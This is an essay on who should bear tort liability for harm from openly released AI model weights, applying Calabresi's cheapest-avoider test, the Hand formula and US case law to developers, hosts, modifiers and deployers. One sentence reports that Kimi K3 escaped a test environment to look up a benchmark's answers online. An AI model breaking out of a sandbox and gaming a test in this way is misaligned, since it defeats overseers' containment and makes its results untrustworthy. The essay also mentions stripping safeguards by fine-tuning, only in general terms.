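# Who can most cheaply prevent harm from openly released AI model weights

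## What open release changes and who is involved

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves. Companies in China, the United States and France publish such models, and businesses, researchers and hobbyists build on them without asking the company that trained them. Some of that use causes harm, and a court or legislature then has to decide who pays. One approach in tort law, under which injured people claim compensation from whoever wronged them, puts the cost on the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. With an open-weight model, several parties could each have prevented some of the harm, and the company that trained the model no longer controls the copies.

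A language model turns text into numbers, combines those numbers with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and uses the result to produce the next word. Training, the expensive part, adjusts the weights over trillions of words until the output is useful. The trained weights are stored as a set of files. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). Open release means putting such files on a public website.

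Open source requires more of an AI developer than releasing a model's weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also expects the developer to disclose how it assembled its training data, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases did so. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) splits an AI system into eight components, from computing power to the people who work on it, and treats openness as a matter of degree for each. The gap between open weights and open source matters for liability because people who download the weights can change the model but usually cannot look up what went into it. The developer still knows things about the model that nobody downstream can easily find out.

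### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Makers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, led the American open-weight models. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with its rivals on DeepSWE, a software engineering test on which Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3.

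| Model | Developer | Country | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 77.9 |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States | 74.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu AI | China | 69.5 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 67.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 59.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States | 56.6 |
| Beam | Reflection | United States | 42.0 |

Amazon's comparison leaves out DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which are all strong Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook the DeepSeek and Xiaomi models on a widely used index only in October, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The American entries are also recent. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Beam and Muse Spark Open, more than twenty Chinese open-weight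 models would have outranked the best Western one. 褚 (2026) reports in *海外开源模型重新提速* that Chinese models made up about 41% of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for open models. When a court in Europe or America tries to hold a developer to account, that developer will therefore often be a company in China.

### What a downloaded copy allows

A customer of a hosted model sends text to the provider's computers and gets text back. The provider can read the exchange, refuse the request or close the account. Someone who has the weights can run the model without connecting to the provider, which gives a hospital and a fraudster the same privacy. Amazon advertises this privacy as a reason to choose Ergo, and Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that businesses want to keep confidential data on systems they control.

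A model's size limits who can run it on their own hardware. Some open-weight models run on a personal device, as Hedlin points out, but the largest do not. For example, a page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a Dell data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. Most people who want to run a model that large will have to rent machines, and the company that rents them out may be able to notice misuse.

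The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a law firm's own contracts. The result is a derivative model, the term for any model made by altering a released one. Closed providers sometimes sell fine-tuning too, and their customers sometimes get a hosted model to break its rules. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop held with the software company GitHub, acknowledges both points but says that closed providers have more direct ways to monitor use and intervene.

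A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are refusals that the developer trained into the weights. Fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance can remove these refusals, and the effort required depends on how the developer built them. Other safeguards are filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. A person who runs the model at home doesn't have to install them.

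Finally, the holder can pass the model on. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) lets anyone copy, modify, publish and sell the company's model. An account called SinterForge keeps a copy of Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) on Hugging Face, and that copy would remain if Moonshot deleted its own page.

### What the developer gives up and what it keeps

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows what control a developer loses by publishing weights. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company offered the model through its own apps and programming interface from 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. It released them on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the files on Hugging Face the next morning. For the twelve days before the release, Moonshot could monitor use, suspend a user, replace the model with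 a corrected version, or withdraw it, as any hosted provider can. After the release, it had this control only over its own service, not over downloaded copies.

Developers cannot recall model weights once they have released them openly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button", and Partnership on AI adds that a developer cannot effectively shut down systems that others have built from its weights. Developers also cannot force updates, which is a more ordinary problem than recall and probably a more frequent one. On 29 January 2026, Moonshot corrected two small errors in the default instructions and formatting of Kimi K2.5. Customers of its hosted service would have received such a fix automatically, but anyone who had already downloaded the model had to learn of the fix and download it.

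The developer can still document the model's limits, publish its test results, warn users about dangers it discovers later, and offer tools such as Llama Guard, a filtering model that Meta gives away to companies that build on open models. It can also attach a licence, though licences have restricted use only weakly. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted its models anyway. In July 2025, Willison notes, Moonshot added only one condition to a standard software licence, requiring very large businesses to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products. The same licence supplies the model "as is" and without warranty. Those terms may bind a company that accepts them, but a stranger injured by the model never agreed to them.

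The developer also has real power over the next release. In August 2026 Kimi K3 drew scrutiny after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before publishing K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts reduced the model's skill by much less than the same round of training had increased it, and they did not affect the copies of K3 already in circulation.

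### One model from training to victim

*Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that open weights split the work of a closed provider among several parties, and that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Kimi K2.5 is a good example because a well-known company built a product on it.

Moonshot is the developer, the organisation that trains the original model and decides whether to publish its weights. It chose the training data, which included about 15 trillion fragments of text and images in the last long training stage alone. It also decided what to test for and what to write in the documentation. Nobody downstream can repeat those choices except at enormous cost.

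Hugging Face is the host, a site or cloud service that stores, distributes or runs other people's models. A host decides what to display about a model's origin, which security checks to run on uploaded files, and whether to restrict or remove a model. If it runs the model on its own machines, it can also monitor use and cut off access, much as a closed provider can, but it sees very little of what people do with models they download. Partnership on AI observes that enforcement through user accounts works better against those who upload models than against those who download them.

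The next party is the modifier, anyone who alters a released model, whether for a legitimate use or to remove its safeguards. Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. A modifier chooses the data for further training and decides whether to retest the model afterwards. Retesting matters even when the modifier means no harm. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the damage.

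Anysphere is also the deployer, an organisation that runs a model in a product or service for others. Suppose an online shop uses Composer 2, and the model generates a command that would erase the shop's customer records. Whether the command runs depends on the permissions Cursor gives the model and on whether a person must approve it first. If it does run, the shop needs backups and a record of what happened to recover. Moonshot controls none of this. The deployer also chooses its supplier. Anysphere told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, for geopolitical rather than safety reasons.

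The user here is the programmer who typed the request and perhaps clicked "approve". A user controls the instructions and, in deliberate misuse, the purpose as well. The victims are the shop, which could have limited the model's access to its database, and its customers, who could not have prevented the harm.

The chain is rarely this orderly. Partnership on AI, which calls the developer a "model provider" and the modifier a "model adapter", stresses that steps can repeat, happen at the same time or be skipped, and that one company may fill several roles. The overlap that matters most for liability is between modifier and user. A person who downloads Kimi K2.5, removes its refusals and runs it on private machines is both, and there is no deployer. The only other parties in the chain are the developer and the host, and both finished their part before the misuse began.

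### Three kinds of harm

**Accidental failure in a product** is damage that nobody intended, such as the erased customer records. The product usually has a known maker, who could usually have prevented the damage through permissions, testing or human approval. Such failures are likely to become more common simply because products now use open-weight models so heavily. Vercel's AI Gateway is a service that passes requests from applications to models. 褚 reports that open-weight models handled 56% of its traffic in August 2026, up from under 10% the previous December.

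**Deliberate abuse of individuals** covers fraud, harassment and sexual images made without the consent of the person they show. The abuser often acts out of sight. Nobel and colleagues describe how criminals have used WormGPT, a tool built on the open model GPT-J, to write malicious software and convincing fraudulent emails. For sexual images, Partnership on AI describes what each party can do. Developers can screen the training data, and both developers and modifiers can add filters. Hosts can act against models tailored to make such images, and deployers can build in detection and a way for people to report abuse. Social media platforms can limit the spread of images they had no part in making. None of these measures stops every image, and a determined abuser can avoid several of them by running an altered model at home.

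**Mass harm** means a large cyberattack, a biological attack or something of comparable scale. *Responsibility follows control* treats it separately from product failure, fraud and abuse because release may be the last moment when anybody has meaningful control. As of July 2026, its author had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had made such harm much easier, but expected that to change. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on exploiting software flaws, came out three months later. That score alone does not show that the model makes mass harm much easier, and the essay argues that a government should ask what a release adds to the tools people already have.

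### The terms of liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim must show that the defendant failed to take such care and that this failure caused the harm. A court would therefore ask, for example, what Anysphere should have tested before giving a model access to a customer's database.

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, whether or not they took reasonable care. In many legal systems, for example, someone who blasts with explosives must pay if flying rock breaks a neighbour's roof, however carefully they worked. The victim still has to prove that the defendant's activity caused the loss.

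Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties. If a court finds a deployer and an anonymous modifier both responsible for a $1 million loss, the victim may collect the full amount from the deployer, which must then try to find the modifier and recover a share.

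## The cheapest-avoider test and how to apply it

Different liability rules give different people a reason to prevent harm. The cheapest-avoider test is one way for a court or legislature to decide who should have that reason. It grew out of work in the 1960s on problems such as straying cattle and car accidents.

### Why the law has to choose

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that stopping a factory's smoke hurts the factory, just as allowing it hurts the neighbours, so somebody has to decide which harm to permit. He was objecting to economists' usual conclusion that the factory should pay for the damage its smoke does.

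Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three steers destroy six, so at $1 a ton the third steer does $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser must pay for damage, the third steer is worth keeping only if it earns more than $3 above its other costs. If the cattle-raiser owes nothing, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the third steer removed, and a cattle-raiser who keeps it gives up that payment. Keeping the steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size and the law affects only which neighbour is richer.

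This result depends on bargaining being free, and Coase stressed that it isn't. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When those steps cost more than the bargain would gain, nobody bargains, and the loss stays with whoever the law first assigned it to.

Some parties involved with an open-weight model can bargain with each other, such as a bank that builds a product on the model and the cloud company that runs it. But a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster's chatbot could never have paid the developer to build a better safeguard, because neither knew the other existed. When the victims are strangers like her, who has to pay for the damage affects how much harm occurs.

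### Minimising harm plus the cost of preventing it

Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, had reached a similar starting point. Medema (2014), in *Juris Prudence*, traces the cheapest-avoider rule to an article that Calabresi published in 1961, almost certainly without knowing Coase's argument. Calabresi wrote that a loss should fall on whoever can best build it into the price of the activity that causes it. He took up Coase's argument in 1965 and admired it, but thought it would seldom work for accidents. Somebody would have to bring large numbers of drivers and pedestrians together to bargain before any accident happened, and each could hope that the others would pay.

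In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi took as axiomatic that accident law exists mainly to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Posner (2005) notes in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* that Calabresi also counted the cost of gathering information and administering the system. On this view, some accidents should be allowed to happen. If a developer spends $3m on a safeguard that avoids $2m of harm, society is $1m worse off, even though fewer people get hurt.

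Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) developed the test further in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of a *Yale Law Journal* article. They repeat the definition of the cheapest avoider from Calabresi's book of two years earlier, which rests on an imaginary bargain. If the loss were assigned to somebody at random, the cheapest avoider would be the person whom the loss bearer would gain most by paying to behave differently. The court works out the bargain that the parties would have made if they could have afforded to negotiate it.

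Two of their clarifications matter for AI. First, the aim is to reduce the cost of accidents, not necessarily their number. A car that protects people in a crash can do more good than a device that prevents crashes. Similarly, backups limit the harm when a model erases a shop's records. Second, the cost of a precaution has to be spread over all the accidents it prevents, so a $100 device that would stop ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident. This supports the case for acting early in the chain, since a developer builds a safeguard once and every copy includes it unless the holder removes it.

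### How the test differs from the Hand formula

American judges already had a way to compare costs. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose, and *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) credits Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the case as the first to use explicit cost-benefit analysis to assign tort liability. Hand wrote that a party is liable for failing to take a precaution if

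B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a deployer could require human approval before a model deletes any data, at a cost of $20,000 a year. Without that step there is a 5% chance each year of a $1m loss. P × L is $50,000, so a deployer who skips the step is negligent. If the chance were 1%, P × L would be $10,000, and the victim would bear the loss. Hand himself doubted that courts could put numbers on these quantities.

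The formula compares the cost of one party's precaution with the harm, but does not show whether somebody else could have prevented the same harm for less. Calabresi and Hirschoff give the example of a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. Both figures are below $100, so both parties are negligent if they do nothing. Under the traditional rule of contributory negligence, a negligent victim recovers nothing. An injurer who knows this can skip the $5 precaution, because the victim will either spend the $50 or lose in court. If the victim spends the $50, preventing the accident costs society $45 more than necessary. If the contributory negligence defence is abolished, a victim who has the cheaper precaution can neglect it, knowing that the injurer will pay.

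Calabresi and Hirschoff also describe a reversed version of Hand's formula, under which a court would make injurers pay for every accident except those the victim could have avoided for less than the cost of the accident. If everyone had perfect foresight, both versions would prevent the same number of accidents. But under Hand's formula victims pay for the accidents that are not worth preventing, and the reversed version makes injurers pay for them instead. Some model failures will be of this kind, however careful everyone is.

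A court applying the cheapest-avoider test decides which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison, and it makes that party pay. The court has less to work out because it does not have to decide whether a precaution was worth taking. If one party knows more and another is better able to act, the court has to weigh those advantages against each other.

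If a developer skipped a further month of safety tests, a judge applying the Hand formula must estimate what the tests would have cost, what they would have found, and how much harm the findings would have prevented. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the judge only has to conclude that the developer was better placed than anyone else to make that estimate. The developer then pays for the harm whether or not the tests were worthwhile, which gives it a reason to run them when they are. This form of strict liability suits a technology that developers understand much better than judges do.

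Posner, a federal judge who reviewed Calabresi's book when it came out, is not persuaded that negligence needed replacing. He complains that Calabresi called the negligence system absurd without studying how it worked, and he cites later research finding that negligence does reduce accidents. He also faults Calabresi for treating a lawsuit as a contest between two parties. Someone hit by a drunk driver whose car had defective tyres would sue both the driver and the tyre manufacturer. Harm from an open-weight model will often involve several defendants too, each of whom could have done something to prevent it.

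### When liability changes behaviour

Naming the cheapest avoider prevents harm only if that party then takes more care. Calabresi's 1965 list of considerations, which Medema reproduces, includes which party can better evaluate the risk, which can better judge how accident-prone the other party is, and which can insure more cheaply. For open-weight models, five conditions cover most of the relevant considerations.

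The party must be able to act before it is too late to prevent the harm. A deployer can change a model's permissions at any time, but a developer's best opportunity comes before it publishes the weights.

The cheapest avoider must also know enough to choose a sensible precaution. This knowledge is usually split between parties. The developer may have measured how well its model writes malicious software but know nothing about a particular hospital's network, while the hospital may know its network but not what the model can do.

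A court must be able to hold the party liable. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, point out that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the court's jurisdiction. Foreign adversaries and anonymous wrongdoers often do not meet that requirement. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, so a legislature cannot make up for a low chance of catching wrongdoers just by raising the penalty.

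The party must be able to pay damages, from its own assets or through insurance. A start-up worth $1m that faces a possible $10m judgment can lose only $1m, so it has reason to take only as much care as it would to prevent a $1m harm.

Finally, the party must respond to liability by taking more care, not just by rewriting its contracts. A deployer that makes its customers promise to cover any damages shifts the loss without reducing it, unless the customers can prevent the harm. But a deployer might also pay its cloud host to monitor for misuse, which would help and is the kind of bargain Coase had in mind.

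The party might instead leave the market. Calabresi worried early on that shifting liability from ranchers to farmers would, over time, produce more ranchers and fewer farmers. He later accepted that bargaining would correct this if there were no transaction costs, but in practice there are. Exit is the right outcome when an activity does more harm than good even with sensible precautions, but it achieves little when somebody else steps in. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where newcomers can enter easily, rules that bind only established companies may push activity towards less scrupulous providers. If an American developer stopped publishing weights for fear of lawsuits, many of its users could quickly switch to a Chinese model of similar ability, so the public would lose the American model and still face most of the risk.

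### The difficulty of naming one avoider

Curl and Rozenshtein accept the cheapest-avoider principle as a starting point but say that people will disagree about how to apply it to AI. In their example, a user relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful about medical claims, and the deployer could have added warnings. A platform that spread the information could have labelled or filtered it, and the user could have checked it. Each of these precautions has a cost, and nobody knows how the costs compare. People also disagree morally about who ought to have acted, and knowing the costs would not settle that disagreement.

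They suggest that the cheapest avoider depends on the kind of harm. For unpredictable failures such as invented facts, developers and deployers may be best placed to invest in prevention. For deliberate misuse, it may be the user, who chose the harmful purpose. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, they suggest that joint and several liability along the whole chain may be appropriate.

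Sorting by harm helps most with product failures, where a victim can usually find a company to sue. It helps less with misuse, because a court often cannot reach the user most to blame. The search for the cheapest avoider then has to continue among the remaining parties, none of whom intended the harm and each of whom could have prevented only part of it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model, and its misuse will cause $10m of expected harm if nobody acts. The developer could spend $2m on a built-in safeguard that cuts the harm by 40%. The host could spend $0.3m on screening uploads and removing models altered for criminal use, which cuts the harm by 15%. These figures are invented.

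Suppose also that the two measures work independently, so that each removes the same percentage of harm whether or not the other is in place. The safeguard leaves $6m of harm, and screening removes 15% of that, or $0.9m. Together they avoid $4.9m.

| Precautions taken | Cost | Harm avoided | Net gain | Remaining harm plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10.0m |
| Host screening | $0.3m | $1.5m | $1.2m | $8.8m |
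| Developer safeguard | $2.0m | $4.0m | $2.0m | $8.0m |
| Both | $2.3m | $4.9m | $2.6m | $7.4m |

The host is the cheaper avoider per dollar of harm prevented, spending 20 cents to the developer's 50. But the developer's safeguard prevents more harm, and its net gain is $0.8m larger than the host's. The last column shows the sum that Calabresi wanted to minimise, which is lowest when both parties act.

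Now suppose that one malicious modifier would cause all the harm and would give up $50,000 in profit by abstaining. That is half a cent for each dollar of harm avoided, which makes the modifier the cheapest avoider by a wide margin. But if the modifier is anonymous or penniless, the threat of a lawsuit will not deter them, so a court that held only the modifier liable would blame the right person without preventing the harm.

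Choosing a single avoider from among the parties a court can reach is also a mistake, because it leaves out a precaution that is worth more than it costs. A judge who looks for the lowest cost per dollar of harm prevented will pick the host and leave the total at $8.8m, while one who looks for the largest net gain will pick the developer and leave it at $8m.

A contract might correct the mistake. If the developer alone had to pay for all the harm, it would gain by paying the host up to $0.9m for screening that costs $0.3m. One developer and one large host could plausibly make that deal, but it is harder when people have copied the model to dozens of sites, because the developer would have to find and negotiate with each host.

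A better method is to ask how much harm each precaution would avoid given what the others are doing. With the safeguard in place, screening avoids a further $0.9m of harm and costs $0.3m. With screening in place, the safeguard avoids a further $3.4m of harm and costs $2m. Both pass because each avoids more harm than it costs. This is the Hand formula with P × L replaced by the harm that the precaution would still prevent, and it allows a court to find more than one party careless.

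The result depends heavily on how much the precautions overlap. Suppose screening caught only altered models that the developer's safeguard would have made harmless anyway. The two measures together would then avoid $4m of harm for $2.3m, a net gain of $1.7m, which is worse than the safeguard alone. Once the safeguard exists, screening is worth its cost only if it removes more than 5% of the remaining $6m of harm. A court or regulator therefore needs evidence of how the measures perform together, because separate tests of each would not show how much they overlap.

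### What economists say about care by several parties

*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) sorts these situations by how one party's care affects the value of another's. Precautions are complements when each makes the other more productive. For example, a developer's method for recognising altered copies of its model is worth more if hosts check for them. Precautions are substitutes when each makes the other less productive. The safeguard and the screening in the $10m example are partial substitutes, even though they are statistically independent, because the safeguard lowers the value of screening from $1.5m to $0.9m.

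Looking for a single avoider makes sense only when the parties' precautions are perfect substitutes, meaning that if one party takes care, the other doesn't need to. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa give the examples of two barges on course to collide, where only one needs to turn, and two bystanders on opposite banks of a river, where only one needs to save a drowning person. Few precautions against misuse of an open-weight model are perfect substitutes. Training a model to refuse requests, screening uploads and checking bank transactions for fraud each stop some attempts and miss others.

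They show that even when precautions are perfect substitutes, putting the loss on the cheapest avoider can produce too little care if the parties do not know each other's costs. A party that skips a precaution pays only if the other party also skips its own and the court then finds that the other's would have cost more. Each party therefore discounts the harm twice, once for the chance that the other will prevent it and once for the chance that the court will blame the other.

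In their simplest case, two parties face a $100 harm that either could prevent, and each party's cost of preventing it is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100. Since neither knows the other's cost, the best they can do is follow a fixed rule, such as taking care whenever it costs $50 or less. The accident then happens 25% of the time. When the court puts the loss on whichever party had the lower cost, each takes care only if it costs about $38 or less, and the accident happens about 38% of the time. The average total cost of harm and precautions rises less, from $50 to about $53, because the parties spend less on care.

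Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that fines avoid this problem. A party that faces a $50 fine for omitting a precaution will take the precaution whenever it costs less than $50, whatever the other party does and whether or not an accident follows. The regulator only has to check whether the party took the precaution, although it needs a rough idea of what precautions usually cost to set the fine. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa assume that the regulator is well run and leave aside dangers such as industry gaining control of it.

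Their model fits open weights imperfectly because it assumes that either party's care alone would prevent the whole accident. With open weights, though, each party is still tempted to rely on the other. A host has less reason to screen if it expects the developer's safeguard to work, and the developer has less reason to build that safeguard if it expects hosts to screen. If a legislature required both precautions and fined whoever omitted one, neither party could gain by waiting for the other.

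## Whether a developer can answer for a model it no longer controls

Fining or suing a developer makes sense only if the developer is responsible for some of the harm. Some people in the AI industry deny that it is, pointing out that by the time anyone misuses an open-weight model, its developer can no longer do anything about it.

### The argument from lost control

The objection has three steps:

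1. Somebody is responsible for a harm only if they had the power to prevent it.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has no power over what other people do with their copies.
3. The developer is therefore not responsible for later misuse.

Both sides accept that the developer loses control of the copies, but they disagree about what "had the power" means. If power at any time is enough, the developer had it, because until release it could run more tests, change the model or keep the weights private. Moonshot used that power when it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The conclusion that a developer can't answer for a released model follows only if responsibility requires power at the moment of the harm, which few people believe in other settings. For example, someone who drops a brick from a motorway bridge is responsible for the windscreen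 it breaks, even though they can't stop the brick once it is falling.

A defender of the developer can reply that the comparison to a brick leaves out the person who, after the release, decides to commit a fraud. The developer might have been able to prevent that fraud only by withholding the model from everybody, including hospitals and researchers. This argument is stronger, but anyone who makes it concedes that the developer could have prevented the harm and claims only that doing so would have sacrificed too much, which will be true for some models.

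Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that liability should attach to specific applications, not the general models underneath them. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks it indefensible to spare developers all liability for misuse they foreseeably enable, but leaves open how much they should bear.

The objection that a developer no longer controls a released model is partly right, because a court cannot sensibly find a developer negligent for failing to recall copies that nobody could recall. But the court can still ask whether the developer took care before the release and warned users about dangers it discovered afterwards.

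A developer also has reason to take more care before release because it will lose control of the model afterward. Ramakrishnan's example is a chatbot that might encourage vulnerable people to kill themselves. A company that hosts the chatbot can retrain it once the problem appears, but the same flaw can go on hurting people for years in downloaded copies. This makes the expected loss in the Hand formula larger, which justifies spending more on tests.

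### Harms nobody could foresee at release

If liability depends on the decision to release, a court has to judge that decision by what the developer knew, or should have known, at the time. This makes it harder for people harmed by an ability discovered later to hold the developer responsible. Ramakrishnan notes that the most effective ways of drawing out a model's abilities, including harmful ones, may become clear only after its release. A developer might test a model with every method known in 2026 and find it useless for writing malicious software, and then in 2028 someone might find a cheap way to make it good at writing such software.

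A developer may still be liable for harm caused by a model it no longer controls. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that exactly how an injury happened doesn't matter in American negligence law if the defendant should have foreseen harm of that general kind. A developer that expects people to try to turn its model into a hacking tool can't excuse itself by saying it had never heard of the technique that worked. Choi thinks a developer has a stronger defence when someone else retrains the model and it then behaves very differently from the original. Some courts might also find that a developer owed no duty to distant victims it could not have foreseen.

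The problem is harder if some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court could not then name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out. The law professor Gabriel Weil uses this possibility to argue for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead despite such a risk can itself be careless. He cites a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, in which Lord Reid said that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, "it should not be played there at all".

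That reply works only when the developer had reason to think the risk was substantial. If nobody had reason to expect a kind of harm, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim. The cheapest-avoider test does not clearly favour shifting the loss to the developer, because nobody knew of a precaution to take. Strict liability might still push developers to research unknown risks. But Choi points out that it gets a developer to reveal superior knowledge only if the developer has some, and otherwise penalises it for releasing the model.

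### When someone else commits the crime

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This can be difficult with an open-weight model, because a criminal might have done just as well with another model. The victim must also show that the connection between the carelessness and the harm was not too remote, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. Another person's crime sometimes breaks this connection.

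The main exception appears in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. If the defendant's conduct was careless partly because of the likelihood of a crime, that crime does not relieve the defendant of liability. For instance, a caretaker who leaves a block of flats unlocked overnight can still be liable for a burglary.

Courts apply this idea unevenly. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court held that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against somebody stealing it and using it to kill. But courts have also held that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences, even though some unlicensed drivers will hurt people. Selling cars is an ordinary and useful business, while stolen anthrax has an obvious criminal use and can kill many people. A model that helps people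 write emails faster is closer to the car, and one that can design a new pathogen is closer to the anthrax. The developer of the second model released it on purpose, whereas the anthrax was stolen, but the developer can at least say that the release did some good.

In 1999 the law professor Robert Rabin gave the name "enabling torts" to cases in which one person's carelessness sets the stage for another person's wrong. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, list some of the situations that raise the problem:

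- drivers who leave the keys in cars that thieves then steal
- hosts whose drunken guests drive home
- gun makers whose marketing arguably makes it easier for criminals to get guns

Goldberg and Zipursky object to a newer version of the Restatement, which they say builds on Rabin's idea. They think it misstates how courts treat defendants who are one step removed from the injury, and that it changes the law without considering the downsides. If they are right, someone who sues the developer of a model that a criminal altered will face more resistance from judges than the Restatement suggests.

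A related rule, negligent entrustment, covers people who hand something dangerous to someone they should know is likely to misuse it, for example by lending a car to a drunk friend. The rule suits developers that choose who gets a model. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that considers its model too dangerous to publish but gives a copy to an outside tester without the basic checks that would have revealed a criminal on the tester's staff. In an open release, the developer doesn't choose the recipients. It knows that some of them are dangerous but not which ones. If entrustment were the only basis for a claim, a developer that vetted people badly could be liable while one that vetted nobody escaped liability. Ordinary negligence avoids this odd result because it applies to both.

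### *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*

In June 2025 the US Supreme Court considered a case about companies that know some of their goods will reach criminals. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor, alleging that they aided and abetted illegal sales to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. Federal law bars most lawsuits against gun makers, but Mexico tried to use an exception for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns and thereby cause the harm (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025).

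The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim against American gun manufacturers. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong, according to the law firm Weil's summary, *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025). Merchants do not become accomplices merely by knowing that some customers will misuse what they buy. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that Mexico was faulting the whole industry for practices that legislatures and voters had declined to prohibit (Howe, *Justices reject Mexico's suit*).

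By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes a useful model is not an accomplice to fraud just because it knows that some fraudsters will download it, but it might be if it advertised the model to them.

The ruling does not settle whether a developer can be liable for carelessness. Mexico had to allege aiding and abetting because of the law that protects gun makers, whereas Ramakrishnan says ordinary negligence law clearly applies to AI developers. The justices had also agreed to consider whether making and selling guns in the United States was the proximate cause of Mexico's injuries, but decided the case without answering. That question is closer to the one a victim of a misused model would raise. Jackson's point could still help developers, because judges may hesitate to treat release in itself as a wrong if a legislature has debated open release and chosen to allow it.

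### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability

Product liability holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries from defective products. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, although a federal court in Florida decided in 2025 that a chatbot did. Ramakrishnan argues that even if AI models are products, product liability is poorly suited to open release.

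Product liability covers only products that somebody sells or distributes commercially. A company that gives a model away to increase demand for its other services is arguably distributing it commercially, but a university or charity that publishes weights for research almost certainly isn't. Judges could extend the law to free releases. But because product liability normally reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who put the model into a free app could then be liable for its defects along with the developer that trained it.

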